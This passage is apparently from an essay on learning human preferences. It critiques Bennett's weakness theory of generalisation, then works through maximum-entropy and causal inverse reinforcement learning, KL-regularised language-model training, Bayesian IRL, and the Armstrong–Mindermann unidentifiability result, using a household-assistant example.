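Bennett's proof counts the parent tasks to which a policy generalises, on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Applied to the original six combinations, it works like this:

1. Take the outputs that could not arise in the child task. These are the last three rows of the table.
2. Any group of them might turn out to be correct in the parent task. Three outputs form 2³ = 8 groups, including the empty one.
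3. All correct policies treat the child's own outputs alike, so a weaker policy must allow more of the unseen outputs. Here {z} allows none of the three and {j, k} allows two.
4. Count the groups that contain only outputs the policy allows. For {z} there is one, the empty group. For {j, k} there are four.
5. Divide by the total. The chance of generalising is 1/8 for {z} and 4/8 for {j, k}.

In general,

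chance of generalising = 2^(unseen outputs the policy allows) / 2^(all unseen outputs).

Each additional unseen output that a policy allows doubles its chance of generalizing, so the weakest policy is the most likely to generalize. A second proof is meant to show that weakness is also necessary, because a policy must allow at least as many outputs as the parent task has correct ones. But this only sets a minimum number of outputs, and a policy can meet it while still allowing the wrong ones.

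The count in step 4 doesn't fit Bennett's definition of a correct policy. Suppose all three unseen outputs become available in the parent task and only the fifth row is correct. Then {j, k} is incorrect by the definition, because it also allows the sixth row. This still counts as a success in step 4, because {j, k} excludes nothing correct. If success required an exact match, each policy would match just one of the eight groups, and {z} and {j, k} would both have a 1/8 chance of success, which is the no-free-lunch result again.

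The two-feature example shows the same contrast. If a rule's weakness is the number of kinds of action it lets the assistant take, "either" is the weakest of the four rules and "both" is the strongest. Each rule is assumed to have a one-in-four chance of being what the owner really wants.

| Rule the assistant adopts | Mixed cases it allows | Chance of an exact match | Chance of excluding nothing she approves of |
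|---|---|---|---|
| "either" | 2 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| "benefits" | 1 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| "agreed" | 1 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| "both" | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Bennett's formula, with two unseen cases, gives the last column. "Either" can't fail this test, because it lets the assistant do everything the owner might approve of. It also lets the assistant switch her tariff and buy the useless warranty when she wants neither, but the test doesn't count such errors. If success meant never allowing anything she would refuse, the order would be reversed and the narrowest rule would rank first.

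### Which kind of success the later versions use

In the doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Bennett credits the AI researcher Nora Belrose with noticing that the proof miscounted tasks, and calls the error significant. The repaired proof keeps the formula but changes what it counts, treating two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even when their inputs differ.

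The repair doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a policy allows an assistant to renew its owner's insurance and to cancel her newspaper. In one task, renewing is correct and the newspaper never comes up, so the policy matches the task exactly. In another, renewing is correct and cancelling is possible but wrong, so the policy fails. Because both tasks have the same correct output, the repaired proof counts them as one success for the policy. It therefore leaves out the cases in which a permissive policy allows too much.

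The thesis also offers an intuition for the result. As data accumulate, fewer policies fit, until only one is left. Bennett suggests that a learner can avoid waiting for that data by choosing a weakest policy from the start. In the two-feature example, this works only if the owner would approve of both mixed cases. If she would refuse both, the last policy left is "both", the most restrictive of the four. An assistant that started with "either" would reach that policy by switching her tariff and then buying the warranty, with her objecting each time.

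In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026), Bennett states openly which test the theory uses. This paper also renames weakness "freedom", because, Bennett writes, people hated the old name. Its definition of a correct policy still requires an exact match on the observed cases. For unseen ones, a new theorem imagines that each unfamiliar context comes with a random demand, which is a non-empty set of outputs that the policy must allow. If N outputs are possible and the policy allows a of them in a given context, the chance that it meets the demand there is

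(2^a − 1) / (2^N − 1).

With four possible outputs, a policy that allows two meets 3 of the 15 possible demands, one that allows three meets 7, and one that allows all four meets all 15. For several contexts, the chances for each context are multiplied together. Bennett points out that the theorem doesn't penalise extra outputs, and that exact correctness would require information about which outputs are forbidden.

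The mathematics therefore supports the least restrictive account that fits as the best choice if the only possible mistake is to leave out something the person wants. This is roughly the case when someone asks for gift ideas, because she can ignore the suggestions she dislikes. An assistant that switches tariffs and buys warranties can also do something the person doesn't want, and that mistake has no weight in the theorem.

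### Are all tasks equally likely?

The second condition is that tasks are uniformly distributed. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) defends it by arguing that any other distribution would mean the environment prefers some goals to others. The thesis adds that any other assumption is unnecessary.

The assumption isn't always needed. If one policy allows everything a second allows and more, the first excludes nothing correct whenever the second excludes nothing correct, whatever the probabilities are. But when each policy allows something the other excludes, the probabilities can decide between them. Suppose one account of an owner's wishes allows only three unusual favours, and another allows only one common favour. If she has an even, independent chance of wanting each of the four, the first account has a 1/2 chance of excluding nothing she wants, and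 the second has a 1/8 chance. If she instead has a 10 per cent chance of wanting each unusual favour and a 90 per cent chance of wanting the common one, the first account is less likely to exclude nothing she wants, at 10 per cent against about 73 per cent, even though it is weaker.

Human wishes resemble the second case more than the first. Almost everyone wants a warm home, and almost nobody wants an assistant to throw away their post unread. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to treating all possibilities as equally likely applies here too. Bennett concedes that another criterion may do better on particular combinations of child and parent task, and claims only that it must do worse over all tasks taken together, but a developer building a household assistant cares about the tasks people actually set.

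### Simmons's objection and policies that leave the verdict open

The sharpest published criticism concerns whether correct policies exist at all. Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to “Is Complexity An Illusion?”*, showed by mathematical proof and exhaustive search that Bennett's theory provides no correct policy for a simple task of sorting items into several classes. (The reply is to Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), which disputes that simplicity itself makes hypotheses generalise.)

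The two-feature example shows how such a failure can arise. A policy must be part of every correct output. One correct output contains the facts "benefit", "agreed" and "approve", and the other contains "no benefit", "not agreed" and "disapprove". They share no facts, so the only statement contained in both is the empty one, which also allows the wrong verdicts. Bennett answers that the vocabulary can include an extra fact that tells the classes apart, a remedy Simmons had also mentioned. Here that fact could be "she approves exactly when she benefits". The remedy works, but the learner can then choose only among the rules its vocabulary can express.

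The vocabulary could also contain the more cautious fact that she approves of actions with both features and disapproves of actions with neither. As a policy, this allows either verdict on the tariff switch, whereas each of the four rules allows only one. It is therefore weaker than all four, and Bennett's learner would prefer it. But in Bennett's account of inference, the learner may pick any output its policy allows, so the assistant would have no guidance about the tariff.

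The recommendation thus depends on how we measure weakness. If we count permitted actions, the weakest account is "either", which lets the assistant go ahead in the mixed cases. If we count permitted verdicts, the assistant should stay undecided about those cases. The second recommendation is easier to defend because the owner's past verdicts don't settle the mixed cases, but it needs a further rule for what to do when the assistant has to act.

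### Experiments on binary arithmetic

Bennett compared weakness with description length on addition and multiplication. Each problem was an eight-bit string, with four bits of input followed by four of output. For example, 10110101 encodes 2 + 3 = 5, since 10 is two, 11 is three and 0101 is five. Each operation has sixteen such strings. The program deleted the bit at one position from every string, and the learner had to restore it after seeing between 4 and 14 of the complete strings. From the hypotheses that fit those examples, the program took a weakest one and a shortest one and tested both on all sixteen strings. It ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

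A hypothesis had generalised if it allowed exactly the sixteen correct strings. Bennett also recorded the average share of the correct strings that each hypothesis allowed.

| Operation | Examples seen | Exact match: weakest | Exact match: shortest | Correct strings allowed: weakest | Correct strings allowed: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
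| Addition | 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis was exactly right in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest in 24 per cent. The margins of error were about 10 percentage points each way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With six examples, the two rates were almost the same. Across the table, the weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest, and the factor of 5 comes from comparing 5 per cent with 1 per cent. In a 2025 survey, Bennett describes the results as an improvement of 110 to 500 per cent, but these ratios amount to an improvement of 10 to 400 per cent.

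The last two columns favour permissive hypotheses because they don't count the incorrect strings a hypothesis allows. The exact-match columns don't have this bias, and the weakest hypothesis does better there too. Bennett's proof can't explain that result, because when tasks are equally likely, every hypothesis that fits has the same chance of an exact match.

The set of available hypotheses must account for part of the result. Bennett describes the hypotheses as formulas of propositional logic, which can pick out any set of eight-bit strings. If the learner could use all of them, the weakest hypothesis would exclude only the wrong versions of strings the learner had already seen. For every other string, it would allow both a 0 and a 1 in the missing place, so it could never match the sixteen correct strings exactly. The weakest hypothesis often did match them, so the program must have been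 choosing from a narrower set, in which even the weakest hypothesis ruled out some errors that the learner had never seen.

The comparison is also limited to one kind of simplicity, because Bennett's theory measures only the length of the hypothesis. Two-part MDL adds the number of bits needed to state the data, which tends to be higher for a permissive hypothesis because it spreads its probability over more outputs. The experiments don't compare weakness with that criterion.

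### Experiments on neural networks

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Bennett later tested the idea on 100 neural networks with the same architecture and training. On handwritten digits, weakness had a modest correlation of 0.37 with how well a network generalised, while simplicity had no predictive value. On pictures of clothing, the correlation for weakness was 0.38, and simplicity was also somewhat predictive.

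*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, from August 2026, examines Explorative Modeling, a training method in which a network makes K attempts at each training example and learns only from the closest one. Bennett did 144 training runs on networks with twelve possible outputs, using six values of K from 1 to 32 and two patterns of targets, with twelve repetitions of each combination. He counted an output as permitted if the network produced it at least once in 240 samples.

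Networks trained with more attempts generally permitted more outputs. When all the targets were equally common, they permitted all twelve by K = 16. But permitting more outputs didn't always improve performance. When how common each target was depended on the context, the chance that at least one of eight samples was right rose from 32 per cent at K = 1 to 71 per cent at K = 8, then fell to 65 per cent at K = 32, even though the K = 32 networks permitted more outputs than the K = 8 networks.

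The second experiment used freedom to choose among trained networks. Bennett created thirty artificial worlds, each with 48 candidate networks. Some of the twelve outputs were much more common than others in training, but all were equally common in the new test contexts. One selector picked the network with the best score on data like the training data. The other picked from the networks within 3 per cent of that score, ranking them mainly by their freedom. Success again meant that at least one of eight samples was right. The freedom-based selector had the higher success rate in 29 of the 30 worlds and raised the average from 31.7 to 38.9 per cent.

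Several features of the design favored the freedom-based selector. Bennett acknowledges that it had access to the test contexts, though not their labels, while its rival did not. It could also choose networks trained with more attempts. When both selectors compared only networks with the same K and the same amount of training, the gain shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 0.6, though it remained positive in all thirty worlds. The test also made rare outputs more common, which favors networks that keep them available.

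The result also depends on allowing eight attempts. Suppose four outputs are equally likely to be right, and a network samples evenly from the ones it permits. A formula in the paper gives a network that permits one output a 25 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in eight attempts, and a network that permits all four a 90 per cent chance. Both have a 25 per cent chance with a single attempt, which is all an assistant gets when it must either switch the tariff or leave it alone.

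Freedom also doesn't measure how often a network uses each permitted output. In Bennett's example, three targets are equally likely. One network splits its samples evenly between two of them. Another permits all three but produces the same one 99.8 per cent of the time. The second has more freedom, yet with two attempts it hits the target about 33 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the first. A learner therefore has to choose how to distribute probability among outputs as well as which outputs to permit.

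### Inferring what people intend

The targets in these experiments were sums, products, images and artificial categories, not human preferences. All had known right answers, and there was nobody whose preferences could be violated when a hypothesis allowed too much. Bennett also appears to be the only person who has published a test of weakness against simplicity. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (2026) adapts the concept of weakness by counting the pairs of things a hypothesis fails to distinguish, but it treats weaker hypotheses as simpler and doesn't test the two criteria against each other.

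Bennett leaves human intent to future work but suggests that a suitable choice of vocabulary could help a learner infer what people mean and intend. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask people to judge many actions, hide their verdicts on mixed cases such as the tariff and the warranty, and use each criterion to choose a rule from the remaining verdicts. They would then need to count separately the actions people wanted that the rule excluded and the actions people objected to that it allowed.

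## The case for the least committed distribution

Choosing the weakest account determines which verdicts a learner allows, but not how probable each one is. The principle of maximum entropy supplies those probabilities. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed it as a rule for turning partial knowledge into probabilities. Under this rule, the distribution satisfies every known constraint and is otherwise as even as possible. Jaynes called the resulting estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" and argued that the usual rules of statistical mechanics follow from it without any further physical argument.

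An assistant that applies the principle attributes no preference to its owner beyond what its observations require. Researchers have used the principle this way for almost two decades, but they use its name both for spreading probability over what a person might do and for spreading it over what she might want. The difference matters most in situations the assistant has never seen.

### Entropy and the exponential form

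The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A verdict that is equally likely to be approval or refusal has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if approval has a probability of 90 per cent, and to zero if approval is certain.

Suppose an owner receives two offers a day, and the assistant knows only that she accepts 1.5 of them on average. Many distributions have that average. Three of them are:

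| Distribution | Accepts neither | Accepts one | Accepts both | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never refuses both | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| She accepts all or nothing | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Maximum entropy | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 1.30 bits |

The top two rows commit the assistant to claims about her that the average doesn't support. The bottom row has the highest entropy of any distribution with this average.

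Lagrange's method of multipliers finds such distributions in general. Let t(x) be a quantity whose average is known to be τ. Here t(x) is the number of offers she accepts, and τ is 1.5. The steps, using natural logarithms, are:

1. Combine the entropy and the two constraints in one expression, with a multiplier for each constraint: −Σ p(x) log p(x) + θ(Σ p(x)t(x) − τ) + μ(Σ p(x) − 1).
2. Set its derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero: −log p(x) − 1 + θt(x) + μ = 0.
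3. Solve for p(x), which gives a constant multiplied by exp(θt(x)).
4. Choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to one: p(x) = exp(θt(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θt(x)) over all outcomes.
5. Choose θ so that the average equals τ.

In the example, exp(θ) is about 2.30, so each additional accepted offer makes an outcome about 2.30 times as probable. If the assistant knows several averages, each has its own θ, and the terms add up inside the exponential. Boltzmann rationality and the Bradley–Terry model have the same exponential form, but there it is an assumption about people, whereas here it follows from knowing only some averages.

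The derivation treats the average as exact, so an average of 1.5 gives the same distribution whether it comes from two days or a thousand. A commenter under *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* objects that a Bayesian would instead consider every past record with this average, predict the next result from each, and weight each prediction by the probability of its record. The commenter accepts that maximising entropy is easier and often works, but asks why it should work.

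### What the worst-case guarantee covers

One answer comes from game theory. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster announces a distribution q, Nature chooses any distribution that satisfies the constraints, and an outcome x occurs. The forecaster's loss is −log q(x), which is large when q gave x a low probability. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected loss. Topsøe had published this result in 1979, but Grünwald and Dawid found that few people knew of it, and they extended it to other kinds of loss.

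The proof is short when the constraints are averages. Under the maximum-entropy distribution, the loss on outcome x is log Z − θt(x). Its expected value depends only on the average of t(x), which the constraint fixes. In the example, the expected loss is therefore 1.30 bits whichever permitted distribution is true. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.30 bits if the maximum-entropy distribution is true, because expected loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution. A forecaster who assumes that the owner never refuses both offers suffers an infinite loss on the first day she does.

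This protects the assistant against being badly surprised, which is different from protecting the owner against harm. Grünwald and Dawid say logarithmic loss is clearly appropriate for data compression and a form of repeated gambling. For other problems, they show that each loss function has its own entropy, and that maximising it gives worst-case protection under that loss.

The two kinds of protection can require very different distributions. Suppose the loss is 1 if the assistant holds back from a tariff switch the owner would have approved, and 10 if it makes a switch she objects to. If she approves with probability p, holding back has an expected loss of p and switching has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). The smaller of the two is the entropy for the tariff problem, and it is highest at p = 10/11 rather than one half. This is the hardest case for the assistant, because both options have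 an expected loss of 10/11. The policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss makes the switch with probability 1/11. A forecast of one half minimises the worst-case logarithmic loss, but it does not depend on the losses in the tariff problem.

Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy. They warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, as can their generalisation of it.

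### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the principle to infer rewards from behaviour. It built on a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, which describes each state by features, such as the type of road or the number of lanes, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Under this assumption, a learner that matches the person's average feature totals earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. But many ways of behaving have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy.

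Their method works as follows:

1. Add up the features along each demonstrated path and average the totals over all demonstrations. Call the result f̃.
2. Give every possible path ζ, with feature totals f(ζ), the probability exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z. The weights θ are the multipliers from the derivation above, and θ·f(ζ) is the path's total reward.
3. Calculate the average feature totals that this distribution predicts, and subtract them from f̃. The difference is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights.
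4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the predicted and observed averages match. The final weights define the learned reward function.

Suppose an owner can walk to work by three routes, only one of which passes a bakery, and takes that one on 80 per cent of mornings. With a bakery weight of zero, each route has a probability of one third, so the gradient is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Adding that to the weight raises the bakery route to 44 per cent, and the next step raises it to 53 per cent. The weight settles at 2.08, where the bakery route has 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. Nothing in the data distinguishes those two routes, so the model gives them equal probability.

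Real networks have too many paths to list. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the person would visit each road.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the least committed distribution on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described the roads and turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and end points.

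| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, better version | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes clearly better than the alternatives, which is difficult when drivers are imperfect. The action-based model applies Boltzmann rationality separately at each junction. Maximum entropy beat all of them by a statistically significant margin, though its lead over the action-based model was small. The test trips were new but used the same road network and features as the training trips, so the experiment is good evidence about unfamiliar journeys but weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of choice.

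Which distribution counts as "most spread out" also depends on what the learner spreads probability over. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first turn. Maximum entropy over paths gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each, and it gives different probabilities for the return journey. Dividing the possibilities differently, or listing one feature twice, can also change which distribution looks least committed.

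### Causal entropy and random outcomes

The 2008 method needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. The entropy of a whole path includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the problem with a traveller choosing between a safe two-step path and a one-step shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal, worth 1, half the time and otherwise leads to disaster, worth −100.

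Suppose each reward arrives on entering a state and the discount factor is 0.1. The safe path is then worth 0.1 and the shortcut −49.5 on average. The path model weights each outcome by its chance multiplied by the exponential of its reward. The weights are exp(0.1) = 1.11 for the safe path, ½ × exp(1) = 1.36 for a successful shortcut, and almost zero for a disastrous one. The model therefore predicts that about 55 per cent of journeys will be successful shortcuts, although no traveller could average more than 50 per cent.

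Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by counting only the uncertainty in each choice, given what the person knows when she makes it. In Gleave and Toyer's notation, the solution is a pair of equations that the learner solves backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions

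The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V is a softened maximum of the Q values. Ordinary planning would use the value of the best action instead. If two actions have Q values of 2 and 1, the person chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry model. For the traveller, the model gives the shortcut a probability of almost zero.

The causal version has its own worst-case guarantee for logarithmic loss, which applies to predictions made one step at a time as events unfold. Ziebart and colleagues also tested it on a simulated helicopter, learning a cost function from five imperfect 100-step hovering attempts that they generated. A controller based on the maximum-margin approach performed poorly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better,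 as measured by the true cost function.

Assuming some randomness in people's choices also makes it possible to infer how strongly they prefer one option to another. If people always chose the best action, doubling every reward would leave their behaviour unchanged. In the causal model, doubling values of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability of the better choice from 73 to 88 per cent, so how consistently an owner chooses is evidence of how much she cares. The inference fails if her inconsistency has other causes, and a systematic error can look like a preference under the model. Even if her behaviour fits the causal model exactly, it leaves some ambiguity about her rewards. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues, who reduced this ambiguity by combining observations from several environments.

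### The KL-regularised objective for language models

A similar objective is common in the training of language models. Gleave and Toyer explain that one scalable form of maximum entropy IRL trains a policy to maximise expected reward plus entropy. Maximising that sum alone would push a chatbot towards giving every string of words some chance, so developers measure spread relative to an existing model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

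KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Grünwald and Dawid show that entropy relative to a reference distribution is minus the KL divergence from it. With a uniform reference, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising ordinary entropy. In language-model training, the reference is the model as it was before this stage, and the new policy π maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖reference),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution again has the exponential form: the probability of a reply is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / λ), divided by a constant. Suppose the reference gives one reply a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, and the reward model scores the second reply 2 points higher. Training to the optimum raises that reply to 45 per cent if λ is 1, and to 86 per cent if λ is 0.5.

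This bias constrains the chatbot's behaviour but doesn't change the reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores unrequested tariff switches highly, the penalty limits how far the chatbot moves towards recommending them but doesn't correct the score. The chatbot also inherits the tendencies of its reference. If the reference gives a reply zero probability, so does the chatbot, however much people would like that reply.

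### Neural networks as reward functions

A weighted sum of hand-picked features works for roads but not for video or conversation, so later researchers replaced it with a neural network. In their 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues present this as a standard way to learn rewards from demonstrations. The network scores a whole sequence of actions, and the sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

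The constant Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible sequence. One solution, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two networks against each other. One network produces behaviour, and the other, which contains the reward function, is trained to distinguish that behaviour from the person's. If training converges, the imitation matches the demonstrations, and the second network has learned how much better each action is than what the person would achieve on average from that state. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the method's theoretical results hold only when actions have predictable outcomes.

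They also point out that the original argument for maximum entropy no longer applies once the reward isn't a weighted sum of features. The method still fits the demonstrations and seems to work well in practice, but matching feature averages no longer determines the form of the reward. The network's inductive bias then has much more influence on how the learned reward scores new situations.

Minor programming decisions can have the same effect. Many programs implicitly give a reward of zero once an episode ends, and some network designs produce only positive rewards before then. An agent trained on such a reward will try to stay alive for as long as possible, whatever the demonstrations contained. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a fixed positive reward for every step until it falls is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping, which a researcher could easily mistake for successful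 preference learning.

Maximum entropy can also work alongside a preference for simplicity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper on sparse and low-rank rewards, uses entropy to model how a person acts and a simplicity bias to infer what she wants. An earlier link appears in the taxi study, where Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that when the feature averages are uncertain, the maximum-entropy solution acquires a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty closely resembles the one Ng and Russell used to keep rewards simple, and it partly addresses the complaint about treating a small sample's average as exact.

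### One reward function or many

Maximum entropy IRL is cautious about behaviour, but it returns a single reward function. Suppose all three of the owner's routes to work have street lights. The observed average for lighting is 1, and the model predicts 1 whatever weight it gives to lighting, so the gradient for that weight is always zero and a weight that starts at zero stays there. If an unlit lane past the bakery opens, the learned reward function gives it the same score as the lit route. It treats the owner as indifferent to lighting, although the assistant has no evidence that she is.

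The alternative is to spread probability over reward functions, as Ramachandran and Amir did in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In their example, a person keeps returning to a state from which chance takes her to one of three places. She could be doing so because she values any of the three. Their method starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

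They calculate the middle term by assuming Boltzmann rationality.

If the prior on the lighting weight gives equal probability to −2, 0 and 2, the record of her walks doesn't change those probabilities, because lighting adds the same amount to the reward of every route. The assistant therefore remains uncertain whether she minds the dark.

How uncommitted this learner is depends on its prior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior for someone with no idea what the rewards are, and a prior concentrated near zero for problems where most states hardly matter. For dungeon games, they built a prior in which similar states tend to have related rewards. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward function under a type of prior concentrated near zero. A Bayesian learner can therefore adopt a preference for simple reward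 functions as its prior.

They compared the two approaches in randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had stopped learning just short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method, with a uniform prior, recovered rewards closer to the true ones, and its policies lost much less value. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping many reward functions, because the methods also made different assumptions about human error. The Bayesian method is also hard to scale because the learner has to examine many candidate rewards. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple settings but had applied methods based on maximum causal entropy to simulated robots.

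Keeping the uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the assistant will act on it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected regret is the best policy for the average of the plausible reward functions. The average of −2, 0 and 2 is 0, so a Bayesian assistant that only minimises expected regret will treat the unlit lane the same way maximum entropy IRL does.

The theorem assumes that the assistant learns nothing more before it acts. Suppose the tariff switch is worth 4 to the owner if she approves and −4 if she doesn't, with equal probability. Switching and holding back both have an expected value of 0. If asking her reduces the value by 1, asking first and switching only if she approves has an expected value of ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, which is better than either. An assistant with a single reward function that scores the switch at 0 has no reason to ask. The spread of possible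 rewards is also useful to a planner that avoids actions that score badly under some plausible reward function, as in inverse reward design.

### One half for each mixed case

In the two-feature example, a uniform prior gives each of the four rules a probability of one quarter. Each mixed case (the tariff switch and the useless warranty) is approved under two of the rules, so its probability of approval is one half.

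A logistic model gives the same answer by a different route. It is the maximum-entropy form for a yes-or-no verdict when the learner matches averages. Code each feature as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and let

P(approve) = σ(w₁ × benefit + w₂ × agreement + c).

In every familiar action the two features have the same value, so the gradients for w₁ and w₂ are identical, and weights that start equal stay equal. Suppose the owner approves of 95 per cent of actions with both features and 5 per cent of those with neither. The weights settle at 1.47 each and c at 0. The tariff switch scores 1.47 − 1.47 = 0, and the warranty also scores 0, so each has a predicted probability of approval of one half.

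The simplicity prior also gave each mixed case 50 per cent. The learners differ in how they connect the two cases, as the table below shows in percentages. The last row is a Bayesian version of the logistic model that gives equal probability to the weight pairs (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3).

| Learner | Approves of the switch | Approves of the warranty | Approves of exactly one | Approves of the warranty, once she has objected to the switch |
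|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 50 | 50 | 95 | 95 |
| Uniform prior over rules | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Logistic, one pair of weights | 50 | 50 | 50 | almost 100 |
| Logistic, three pairs of weights | 50 | 50 | 77 | 77 |

Under the uniform prior, her objection provides no evidence about the warranty, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Any useful version of maximum entropy therefore depends on features or a prior that somebody chose.

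The logistic model generalises, but in a questionable direction. When c is 0, its scores for the two mixed cases always add up to zero, so an objection to one counts as evidence that she wants the other. If the assistant refits a single pair of weights after one objection, with no penalty on their size, it becomes almost certain that she wants the warranty. Spreading probability over three pairs of weights lowers that confidence to 77 per cent. None of these versions can represent an owner who insists on both features.

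The figure of one half also depends on her verdicts in familiar cases being symmetrical. If she approves of 95 per cent of actions with both features, as before, but rejects 99 per cent of those with neither, c falls to −0.83 and the predicted approval for each mixed case drops to about 30 per cent. She has given no verdict on any mixed case, so the assistant is less likely to switch her tariff only because she more reliably rejects useless, unrequested purchases.

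## Whether any of the three can separate what people want from the mistakes they make

Standard IRL models assume that people act optimally or make random errors, but people also repeat the same mistakes. Suppose an assistant's owner stays up late every night and is tired every day. The assistant could conclude that she enjoys late nights, and suggest another film at midnight. Or it could conclude that she wants to sleep but gives in to temptation, and dim the lights at ten. Both conclusions fit everything she does, so the assistant needs some other reason to choose between them.

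### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They generously assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in states she has never been in. Even so, they prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π.

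The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

A day with two states shows the difficulty. In the morning the owner can eat breakfast or skip it, and in the evening she can stay up or go to bed. She always eats breakfast and always stays up. The table gives five accounts of her behavior. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, the anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lowest, and the indifferent planner ignores rewards and produces her policy.

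| Account | Planner | Reward for eating / skipping | Reward for staying up / bed | What maximising the reward leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | greedy in the morning, anti-greedy in the evening | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | breakfast and sleep |
| She wants nothing | indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | anything at all |
| She wants to do what she does | greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | breakfast and a late night |
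| She wants to avoid what she does | anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | no breakfast, and sleep |
| Opposite of reasonable | anti-greedy in the morning, greedy in the evening | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | no breakfast and a late night |

The three middle rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, which they build the same way for any policy. All five accounts predict her behaviour perfectly. If the reasonable account is true, an assistant has a regret of 1 per day when it acts on the account in which she wants to do what she does, or on the one in which she wants to avoid it. It has a regret of 2 per day when it acts on the opposite account.

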